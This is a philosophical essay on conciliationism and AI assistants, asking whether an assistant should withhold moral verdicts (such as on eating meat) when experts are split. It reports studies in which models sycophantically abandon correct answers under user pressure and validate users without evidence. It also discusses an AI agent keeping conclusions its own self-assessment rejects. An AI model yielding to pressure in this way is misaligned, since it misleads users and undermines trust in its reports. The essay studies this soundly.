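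Konigsberg argues that the theorem does not apply to language models because they have no beliefs. A model may write "The probability of rain is 70 percent" because those words are a likely continuation of the text so far, not because it has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If it gives a new answer after reading an objection, it has processed a longer text rather than revised a belief. Models might otherwise seem to fit the theorem unusually well, since two copies of a model are identical and can read everything the other writes.

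Models also lack private evidence in Aumann's sense. Two copies of a model can answer the same question differently because the software picks words partly at random. Two companies' models can differ because their developers built them differently. Konigsberg calls both cases "pseudo-disagreement" and concludes that they are evidence about the models, not about the world. So when a model disagrees with you, you have no reason to revise your view.

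This argument proves too much, because it also applies to the standard example of a disagreement that should make people less confident. The two friends at the restaurant saw the same bill but got different answers from it. Neither had private evidence, so by Konigsberg's test their disagreement should give them no information about the bill. Peer disagreement matters largely because people with the same information make mistakes, whereas Aumann's theorem is about people who reason perfectly from different information.

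An answer can be evidence even if it is partly random. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 percent of the questions whose true answer is yes, and to 10 percent of those whose true answer is no. If you start at even odds that the true answer is yes and the model answers "yes", your odds should rise to 9 to 1, even though another run might have produced "no". A model's answers are evidence if the model is more likely to give them when they are true than when they are false, and Konigsberg gives no argument that it isn't.

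### The thermometer model

A thermometer has no beliefs about the weather, but its readings are still useful evidence. Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, explain how Christensen uses this comparison in the Simple Thermometer Model. On this model, if you form a credence and then get evidence about your own reliability, you should set your reasoning aside, treat your original credence as an instrument reading, and adopt the credence that someone who knew the instrument's reliability would form from that reading.

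Chaturvedi and Kashyap give the example of Gargi, an expert logician with a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from some premises. In one version, she learns that Maitreyi, who is equally reliable, has a credence of 0.1. In the other, she learns that she has taken a drug that makes her get only half of such problems right. She should move to 0.5 in both versions. The drug version doesn't involve anyone else's opinion, so evidence that should lower your confidence needn't come from something with beliefs.

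An assistant's answer can also be direct evidence about a moral question. If a user has good reason to think that an assistant is right about 70 percent of moral questions, its disagreement should lower her confidence as much as disagreement from an equally accurate person would, whether or not the assistant believes what it says.

But Christensen doesn't think people are merely thermometers. Chaturvedi and Kashyap report a distinction between *accuracy-peers*, whose opinions are equally good indicators of the truth, and *rationality-peers*, whose opinions are equally good indicators of what it is rational to think. An assistant without beliefs might be an accuracy-peer without being a rationality-peer. That would be enough for step 3, which depends only on how likely the assistant is to be right.

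Researchers have found that models have internal states that track whether statements are true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold, but this misses the point, because people can rely on a thermometer that has no beliefs. Konigsberg's other reply is better: later training can separate a model's output from those internal states. If a developer trained an assistant to give one answer about meat, or to give none, its output would reflect what the developer wanted, however well its internal states tracked the truth.

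### Authority without belief

The same dispute arises over whether an AI can be an *epistemic authority*, a source you have reason to trust because it is much better placed than you are. Rico Hauswald argues that it can. Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that the usual definition requires an authority to know or understand its subject, which language models arguably can't do without beliefs. Yet people rely on them much as they rely on experts. We could deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition.

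Hauswald changes the definition so that you defer to a system when you treat its outputs as strong enough indicators of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs must also be reliably connected to the truth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. That is an odd use of the word "authority", but it doesn't weaken the thermometer argument, because you should still change your mind if you think a tree is 50 years old and then count 80 rings.

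Mizrahi rejects Hauswald's proposal, arguing that language models are "bullshit machines" and can't take responsibility for what they say. Something can be reliable without caring about truth, as thermometers are. But not caring would make a model's reliability harder to take on trust where nobody can check the answers, as in ethics. Responsibility matters when deciding whom to blame, and a company can accept some of it, but it has little to do with how likely an answer is to be true.

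*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and experts against recent criticism by Boisseau. In their view, the comparison was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that an AI may be a new kind of thing, both a scientific instrument and an expert.

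Bell thinks there is little to gain from redefining such terms. We can treat an AI like a human giving testimony whenever the two are alike in the features that matter to our question. To choose between two human experts, for example, we look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, and we can do the same for two AI systems. This approach is practical, but on disputed moral questions we again lack a track record to examine.

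Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be authorities, but argues that users should treat a system's output as a *contributory reason*, which they weigh together with the reasons they already have. On an opposing view, a user should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict, because she is less reliable than the system and mixing in her own judgment will make her wrong more often. Lange objects that AI systems can miss things users know and that their opaque reasoning makes mistakes hard to spot.

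Lange's rule is to defer to a recognized authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

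An assistant's verdict on eating meat falls under at least two of these. Nobody has validated an assistant on disputed moral questions, and if it is about as reliable as moral philosophers, many comparable authorities disagree with it whichever side it takes. A user could still give the assistant's opinion some weight. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, and narrow, well-tested tools such as those for medical imaging come closest.

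### A model that learned from both sides

According to Pozzi and colleagues, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argue that a doctor might reasonably defer to a diagnostic system because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Suppose five dermatologists each classify 80 percent of skin images correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer will be correct about 94 percent of the time, so a system that learned to reproduce it would be more accurate than any one of them.

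Moral philosophers are almost evenly split on eating meat, so their views can't improve an assistant's in this way. An assistant that reproduced the majority answer would be choosing a side because of a three-point lead. If it instead learned mainly from people who write about animals, the side it leaned towards would depend on who chooses to write about them.

Under Barnett's test for dependence, an assistant's answer about meat adds nothing to what you already knew if you could have predicted it from what philosophers had written on the subject and how the developers had trained the assistant. The assistant would also be counting some philosophers twice if it treated its own leaning as an additional vote alongside theirs.

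But an assistant may do more than repeat opinions. It might read the same arguments as the philosophers and make different mistakes, in which case its verdict would be additional evidence. It might even find a flaw that they had all missed. Philosophers could then check its explanation of the flaw for themselves, just as mathematicians can check an AI's proof without regarding the AI as their peer. Conciliationism is about how much weight a verdict deserves on its own, so an assistant with a good new argument could change people's minds without being anyone's peer.

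### Many copies, one witness

A popular assistant may discuss the ethics of eating meat with a million users on the same day. Every conversation uses the same model, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in most of the others. If the assistant tells all these users that eating meat is wrong, its answers are therefore much weaker evidence than a million people reaching that conclusion independently.

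Asking the same model many times helps only a little. Suppose its usual answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, and it gives that answer in 80 percent of runs. A single run will be right 56 percent of the time. The majority of 101 runs will almost always match the model's usual answer, so it will be right 60 percent of the time, and more runs won't improve on that. If 101 independent judges were each right 56 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 89 percent of the time.

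Konigsberg argues that agreement among models from different companies mostly reflects their overlapping training data, but doesn't measure how much. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, five models would provide less evidence than two independent ones. If many philosophers discuss the ethics of eating meat with the same few assistants, their own opinions will also become less independent.

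### How much superiority would matter

Step 3 fails only if the assistant is better placed than the philosophers. Its developers may not be sure whether it is. Suppose that philosophers are evenly split and the assistant leans towards thinking that eating meat is wrong. If it is superior, it is right about such questions 80 percent of the time, and otherwise its leaning is no better than a coin toss. If *s* is the developers' credence that it is superior, then

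credence that eating meat is wrong = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 0.3*s*

If belief requires a credence of at least 0.6, and a superior assistant would be right 80 percent of the time, the developers need only be one-third confident that the assistant is superior. But 80 percent is a lot to expect on questions that divide experts evenly. If a superior assistant would be right only 65 percent of the time, they would need to be two-thirds confident.

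Under Independence, the developers can't treat the assistant's belief that eating meat is wrong, which half the philosophers reject, as evidence that the assistant is superior. They currently have no strong evidence that it is better placed than philosophers on this question. This supports step 3, but it doesn't show that the assistant is exactly the philosophers' equal.

The table shows what conciliationism requires in four cases, again assuming an even split among philosophers. "Inferior", "peer" and "superior" describe the assistant relative to those philosophers, not to its users.

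| The assistant is | The assistant should | Its users should | Its developers should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior | Suspend judgment and give its own leaning less weight than a philosopher's opinion | Give its opinion less weight than a philosopher's, though it may still be more reliable than they are | Accept step 3 and rely more on experts where experts largely agree |
| A peer | Suspend judgment and count its leaning as one opinion among many | Treat its opinion like one more philosopher's, allowing for what it learned from the others, and count all its copies once | Accept step 3 and not treat agreement between similar models as independent support |
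| Superior | Keep some confidence in its view despite the split | Move towards its view if they have good independent reason to think it superior | Reject step 3, but only on evidence that doesn't rely on its disputed verdicts |
| Not a believer at all | Do nothing, since it has no confidence to lower | Treat its answer as an instrument reading and give it the weight that its reliability deserves | Apply the rule to their own moral beliefs, using the assistant's answers as evidence only as far as they have reason to think them reliable |

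## How language models respond when contradicted

An assistant that follows the conciliatory rule changes its confidence in proportion to its critic's reliability. A *sycophantic* assistant moves towards whatever the user seems to want. The two can look identical in a single conversation. Suppose an assistant leans towards the view that eating meat is wrong, a user replies "I don't think so", and the assistant becomes less sure. It may be treating her as a fairly reliable judge, or its training may have taught it to agree with people. Telling which requires seeing how it responds when somebody else makes the same objection.

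One user's objection should hardly move an assistant that already knows experts are divided on the question. Suppose the assistant's credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.6, and the user gets such questions right 52 percent of the time. Her disagreement should lower its credence to about 0.58, or slightly less far if her view comes from arguments the assistant has already counted. An assistant with a million users can also expect thousands of objections whichever side it takes, so a single objection is almost no evidence about which side is right. Repeating the objection adds no evidence, as Elga pointed out about the stubborn friend. But a fact or an argument that the assistant hadn't considered would be first-order evidence, and it could justify a large change however unreliable the user is.

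### Separating evidence from flattery

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure sycophancy by changing who holds an opinion. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion attributed to the user. A shift in response to the third party may be a reasonable reaction to evidence. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy. The method doesn't require known correct answers, so they could apply it to moral judgments about short stories as well as to predictions about how conversations would end. They found these further shifts across several models.

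A model may be justified in shifting its view further when the user disagrees than when an unnamed outsider does. A user asking about a quarrel with her sister knows more about it than the outsider, so her opinion may deserve more weight. This justification is much weaker when she asks about eating meat.

Atwell and colleagues also check whether the probabilities a model states are consistent with one another. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and judges some new evidence twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, it should raise that probability to about 0.67. A model that jumps to 0.9 has overreacted. Sycophancy mostly increased the error in models that overreact. In models that usually react too little, it sometimes brought the answer closer to the right figure, but only because the model was deferring to the user.

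### How much weight models give to different critics

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from a user. The higher a source's stated record of accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

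A purely sycophantic model would have sided with the user. Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's mistake had about the same influence in both cases. So the models do something like conciliating. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which conciliation doesn't explain.

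The models also differed greatly in how often they adopted the answer they heard. In a further test, the model had got half the questions wrong, and on those the claim it heard was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 percent of the time. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 resisted credible sources almost as much as it resisted users, while Sonnet 5 usually accepted the answer from either. A good conciliator would rarely adopt an unsupported user's answer but would usually adopt one from a source more reliable than itself.

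Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both figures, although they mentioned only the user. In smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy, which also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Training an assistant to resist pressure from its users may therefore also make it less responsive to philosophers who disagree with it.

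In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared a model's changes of mind with the changes probability theory requires. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. Then they told it that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent, had given the same answer, the other answer or an answer they didn't reveal. They showed Gemma its earlier answer in some runs and hid it in others.

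Under the conciliatory rule, you should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than you are. Gemma switched much too easily when it couldn't see its earlier answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if your confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When Gemma's confidence in its answer to a two-option question was below 0.77, it usually gave way to contrary advice even from an adviser who was right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Above that threshold, it abruptly became resistant. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supportive advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues think this is more than sycophancy, because a sycophantic model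 would also give too much weight to agreement.

When Gemma received contrary advice, it switched answers 39 percent of the time if it could see its earlier answer and 85 percent of the time if it could not. Seeing the answer no longer reduced switching when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from another model. Gemma thus favoured an answer because it was its own, which conciliationists say nobody should do, but it also gave contrary advice too much weight.

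Nobody knows whether the same thresholds hold for current assistants or for moral questions. If they do, a developer who used the conciliatory rule to make an assistant suitably modest about ethics could also make it easier for any user to persuade. The rule would leave the assistant with a moderate credence about eating meat, such as 0.6, and at that level of confidence even worthless advice usually changed Gemma's answer.

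### Tone and judgment

An assistant can sound as if it has changed its mind when it hasn't. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put scripted challenges such as "That's completely false" to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies and softened it in another 18 percent. Yet 85 percent of replies validated the user in some way, and 59 percent of the replies containing an explicit apology kept the claim unchanged.

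The models apologized more often when the user's tone was stronger, in about 22 percent of replies to mild challenges and 42 percent of replies to strong ones, though the strong challenges contained no more evidence. Models abandoned their claims at rates ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for a small DeepSeek model.

These figures don't show which models behaved well. Holding firm was usually right on factual questions, where about 96 percent of the first answers were correct, but requests for advice had no answer key. When users challenged advice, the models referred them to someone else in 57 percent of replies about health but only about 14 percent of those about politics or religion. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that models do this where there is an obvious professional to recommend. Eating meat is more like politics in this respect, since few people would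 recommend consulting a moral philosopher about it.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested models' moral advice using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged every story twice, once as the user's own and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the change in perspective made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model blamed people less when they were the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

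Isley and colleagues then asked two of the models to be more *receptive*, meaning to show that they had considered the other person's view even if they rejected it. The models' verdicts became more lenient, with Sonnet 5's score rising from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models reached a judgment first and only then reworded it, their scores barely rose, to 0.48 and 0.50, but their replies were still much more receptive. In a separate experiment with 200 people, readers preferred receptive replies to blunter ones with the same verdict, even when they agreed that the person asking was in the wrong.

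An assistant can therefore be kind without giving way, at least if it reaches its judgment before choosing its words. But the people in these stories only gave their side of a conflict and didn't reject a verdict the model had already given. Sonnet 5, which was even-handed here, adopted users' factual claims 78 percent of the time in experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

### Stable views and undecided answers

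An assistant can adjust its view in proportion to a critic's reliability only if that view is fairly stable to begin with. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four moral dilemmas, with three differently worded prompts for each of three ethical traditions. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers within the same tradition.

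The study's most striking figure is a contradiction rate of 78 percent, but it comes from seven of nine pairs of answers to one dilemma, about lying to a dying mother with dementia. Average rates were 25 percent for prompts about duties, 22 percent for prompts about consequences and 14 percent for prompts about character. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In one example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in another. Most people would think those answers compatible. The study gives some reason to worry about the effect of wording, but it provides little evidence of how often a current assistant would contradict itself about eating meat.

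An assistant that follows step 1 must also be able to remain undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the models could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. They rarely did, though people often chose the coin. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

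Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models gave undecided answers more often after training, but more than 60 percent of those answers were in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person was undecided.

Someone might flip the coin because she firmly believes that both patients have an equal claim, so choosing it doesn't necessarily show that she has suspended judgment. Even so, the results suggest that developers can't rely on a model to hesitate where people do. It would be safer to have the assistant look up how experts divide on a question than to rely on its own uncertainty.

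### Whether an AI should obey its own doubts

Under the conciliatory rule, an AI should give up a conclusion once it accepts that its reasoning was probably flawed. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that always doing so can make an AI worse at correcting its mistakes.

In Agolli's opening example, an AI agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent's *self-assessment*, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning and rejects the conclusion. The agent keeps the conclusion anyway, which makes it akratic. Its designers could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

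Defenders of the right-reasons view and of level-splitting would deny that rationality requires the veto here. The best defence of the veto avoids that dispute. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either keep all the conclusions it is warned about or drop them all, and dropping them is better if most warnings are accurate. Agolli takes this defence from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that people can't normally be more selective, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

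The process that decides which conclusions an AI keeps might be able to use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the AI's self-assessment can't consult. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and unsound in 900. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. The signal is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the unsound ones.

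| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The self-assessment has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The 1,000 cases then divide as follows:

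| Signal present? | Check favourable? | Sound | Unsound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | 1 | Kept and approved |
| Yes | No | 57 | 44 | Kept but rejected |
| No | Yes | 2 | 19 | Dropped but approved |
| No | No | 3 | 836 | Dropped and rejected |

The self-assessment is right 920 times in 1,000, since it approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 unsound ones. But the agent has already dropped 836 of those 880 because they lacked the signal. The veto makes a difference only to the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. The self-assessment's high accuracy comes mostly from easy cases where it isn't needed, and most of its mistakes are among these 101. Imposing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

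The self-assessment is still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it rejects in self-assessment are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. Suppose that reporting a conclusion is scored the same way as keeping one, and that each check is always accurate but subtracts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 doubtful conclusions unchecked would score 13, while checking them and reporting only the sound ones would score 36.8. Checking the other 39 would lower the score. So the agent does best if it keeps the doubtful conclusions for its own reasoning and checks them before reporting them.

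In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly flags this as an error. From the outside, this conflict looks like the one about the security flaw, so an observer can't tell from the conflict alone whether the conclusion or the self-assessment needs correcting. Rewarding the agent when the two agree doesn't solve the problem, because it could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

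Agolli therefore proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*. When the self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent should scrutinize that conclusion. The agent should be required to withdraw it on that basis only if there is evidence that such a requirement would make the agent better at telling sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

The result depends on the numbers assumed in the example. If the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were three points instead of one, following the signal would score −40, and deferring to every warning would be better. Agolli doesn't claim that any current system fits the description. The threshold that Kumaran and colleagues found suggests that a model's confidence, an internal signal, can affect which answers it keeps. But their experiment was about whether answers were correct, and bad reasoning can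 lead to a correct answer. No study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, or shown that such a signal guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning even though the model can't use it to assess itself.

Agolli's examples come from software and accounting, so applying the argument to moral questions extends it. The warning would then be that philosophers at least as well placed as the assistant are evenly split over eating meat, so reasoning like the assistant's goes wrong about half the time. That is much milder than a warning that is right nine times in ten. If half the conclusions it applied to were sound, then under Agolli's original scoring, relying on any signal even slightly more common among the sound ones would do better than dropping them all.

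Nobody has validated a signal of sound moral reasoning in any model, so an assistant can't yet use one to justify keeping its verdict when others disagree. To validate one, researchers would need a collection of moral arguments already known to be sound or unsound, which is hard to assemble without an answer key. Until they do, an assistant's strong confidence that eating meat is wrong is a poor reason to set aside philosophers' disagreement.

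## From suspended belief to a withheld verdict

Suppose an assistant has weighed the arguments about eating meat, considered the split among philosophers and suspended judgment. A user then asks it which side is right. Under step 4, the assistant shouldn't reply that eating meat is wrong or that it is permissible, because one should not assert what one should suspend judgment on. Most philosophers who write about assertion would agree, but they disagree about what makes an assertion improper, and that affects how well supported step 4 is.

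### The rules of assertion

On the best-known account, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), you should assert something only if you know it. This explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement. It also explains why some statements are improper even when they are very likely true. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets and nobody has announced the result. A friend shouldn't tell you flatly that your ticket has lost, because she doesn't know it, although she is almost certainly right. She could say that it has almost certainly lost. By Williamson's rule, an assistant shouldn't assert that eating meat is wrong merely because it has a high credence in that claim.

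Kent Bach thinks the only rule specific to assertion is sincerity, so you should assert only what you believe. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), holds that you should assert only what it would be reasonable for you to believe, whether or not you believe it. Her example is a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe this, but she recognizes that the evidence supports it and thinks her pupils should be taught accordingly. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertion is entirely proper.

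| You should assert only what | An assistant that has rightly suspended judgment on meat | An assistant that should suspend judgment but still believes eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| you know | may not give a verdict | may not give a verdict |
| you believe | may not give a verdict | may say that eating meat is wrong |
| it is reasonable for you to believe | may not give a verdict | may not give a verdict |

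Step 4 fails under Bach's rule because it is about what one *should* suspend judgment on. If an assistant ignores the philosophers and remains convinced, Bach would fault its belief, not its honest report of that belief. The difference matters little to developers, who would want to correct the belief anyway.

Lackey's rule suits an assistant best. If Murcia Carbonell is right that an AI believes nothing, a rule about the speaker's beliefs either forbids an assistant from saying that Paris is in France or doesn't apply to it. But developers can ask what is reasonable to believe given the evidence and train the assistant to assert that, as the teacher does. Under Lackey's rule, step 4 is very plausible if the first three steps are correct.

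### What an undecided assistant may still say

None of these rules requires silence. An assistant that can't assert "eating meat is wrong" can still say that philosophers are split, or that a particular argument fails. For example, someone who eats pork because he thinks pigs feel no pain has a bad argument, whichever side is right about meat. The assistant can also report a credence of 0.55 in that claim, or say that it leans slightly towards vegetarianism. Neither reply is a verdict in the sense used here, because the assistant doesn't say which side is right.

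An assistant's reports about its own views also have to meet the rules of assertion. If it would give a probability of 0.7 under one wording of a question and 0.4 under another, it has no good basis for telling the user that its credence is 0.55. If it leans strongly one way, it shouldn't say "I have no view on this." It can say that it would rather not share its view, which withholds the verdict without misleading the user.

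Arguing a case on request isn't the same as asserting its conclusion, as long as both sides understand the request. A law student who argues for the defence in a mock trial hasn't told anyone that the defendant is innocent.

Barnett's *Philosophy without Belief* (2019) would allow an assistant to go further and defend a view as its own. Barnett asks how philosophers can sincerely defend controversial views if conciliationism forbids them to believe those views. Fleisher answered that they can endorse a theory for the purposes of inquiry, while Barnett answers that they can hold the view they reach when they set disagreement aside and reason only about the arguments.

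In a hypothetical logic team, five people each work on a problem alone and then vote aloud in turn. One member reaches an answer, then hears a teammate who is at least as good vote for the other answer. The member should now doubt their answer but still vote for it, because the team does better when its members vote on their own reasoning. If each member is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if everyone copies the first voter.

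An assistant could likewise say, "Setting aside expert disagreement, the case against eating meat seems stronger to me." That would be sincere if its own reasoning favoured that side. But the logic team benefits because its members reason separately, whereas a popular assistant gives much the same answer in a million conversations. The audience is also different. Sanford Goldberg has argued that philosophers can properly assert things on weaker grounds than usual because everyone in the discussion knows the claims are contested. A user planning her meals may not know this, and may take the remark as advice.

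### When somebody has to eat

Someone who suspends judgment about whether eating meat is wrong still has to decide what to eat. Matheson argues in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016) that, roughly, you should refrain from an action if you know that refraining isn't wrong and you should either believe that the action is seriously wrong or suspend judgment about whether it is. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat lentils, so on this principle, if you should suspend judgment about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, you should eat lentils instead.

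The word "seriously" makes the principle harder to apply. Philosophers are split over whether eating meat is wrong at all, and the PhilPapers survey didn't measure how wrong they think it is. Some of those who think it is wrong may consider it a minor wrong, like breaking a trivial promise. If a third of them do, only about 30 percent of philosophers think eating meat is seriously wrong. A 30/70 split is too lopsided to require suspending judgment under the 40/60 standard.

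Critics can also object that the principle requires too much of people. Informed people disagree about whether it is seriously wrong to spend money on luxuries when the same money could save a child's life, and few people think it would be wrong to give the money away. Under the principle, anyone undecided would have to give up restaurants and holidays. A woman who had suspended judgment on abortion would have to continue an unwanted pregnancy, however great the burden on her, since even defenders of abortion rights think it is permissible to continue it.

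A defender could include those costs. If *p* is your credence that the action is wrong, *W* is how bad it would be if it were wrong, and *b* is what you would lose by refraining, you should refrain when

*p* × *W* > *b*

With a credence of 0.5, the wrong has to be more than twice as bad as the loss. That condition is easy to meet for someone who would barely miss meat, but much harder for the pregnant woman. But the formula has its own problems. It needs a common scale for moral wrongs and personal losses, and it no longer applies only to evenly disputed questions, since a credence of 0.01 is enough if the wrong would be more than a hundred times as bad as the loss.

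Brian Weatherson raises a different worry in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), that a person who acts out of moral caution has the wrong motive. She might give up meat to avoid the risk of doing wrong, when a good person would do it for the sake of the animals. But she may care about animals and be unsure how much their deaths matter, and then her motive is not odd.

An assistant has the same problem when a user asks it to act. If she tells it to order dinner for six, it has to choose some food. An assistant deciding which of two similar patients should get a kidney can suggest tossing a coin, but few hosts would want to choose a menu that way. Matheson's principle, applied directly to the assistant, seems to require a vegetarian meal every time. But one of its conditions probably isn't met. The dinner is hers, so overriding her choice without telling her may be wrong even though there is nothing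 wrong with a vegetarian meal. The assistant should ask her or, if it can't, buy what she would want. This respects her right to choose, but it isn't neutral about meat, because most users will end up with some.

Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because a user who asks whether to give up meat and hears only that experts disagree will probably keep eating it. The assistant can instead give conditional advice. It can tell her that if she thinks there is an even chance that eating meat is seriously wrong, and she would hardly miss it, she has a good reason to stop. This helps her act on her own doubts without telling her whether they are justified.

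### The rules companies have written

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave, and use them in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith set out what the company wants from its assistant, Claude.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair on political and social topics, and wants Claude to deserve that regard. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may change these defaults within limits.

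OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI reorganized it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026): care, support for human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and faithfulness to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

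The 2025 edition of the Spec had more specific rules, which required the assistant to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so these rules probably still describe what OpenAI wants.

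Parts of Anthropic's document resemble the argument about assistants. The document calls for several perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, much as step 1 calls for suspended judgment where experts are split. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to treat moral questions with the humility appropriate to empirical ones and to aim for calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions, and a conciliationist would approve of both aims.

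But the rule about political opinions rests on trust and professional conduct. A doctor may be certain that abortion is permissible and still not mention it to patients, who need to be able to trust her whatever they think about abortion. The details of the rule fit this explanation better than the conciliationist one. The rule covers unsolicited opinions, and a user's request wouldn't give Claude a reasonable basis for a verdict if it lacked one. Operators can also change the default. A company that runs debate practice may want Claude to argue for one side, but that doesn't reduce the disagreement among experts.

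If researchers showed that an assistant was much better at ethics than any philosopher, step 3 would be false, and the conciliationist reason for withholding a verdict would disappear. OpenAI's concern for human agency would remain, because people can lose the habit of thinking for themselves even if their adviser is always right. Anthropic's position is in between. Askell and Carlsmith accept that people may depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the source is. Users can't easily meet that condition in ethics, because they have no agreed set of answers to check the assistant against.

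Concern for autonomy doesn't always favour withholding a verdict. A user who asks what an assistant thinks about eating meat may just want another opinion, and refusing to give one can be condescending. Askell and Carlsmith themselves warn against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Whether a verdict would weaken the user's own judgment depends on how people use moral advice from AI.

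### How people use moral advice

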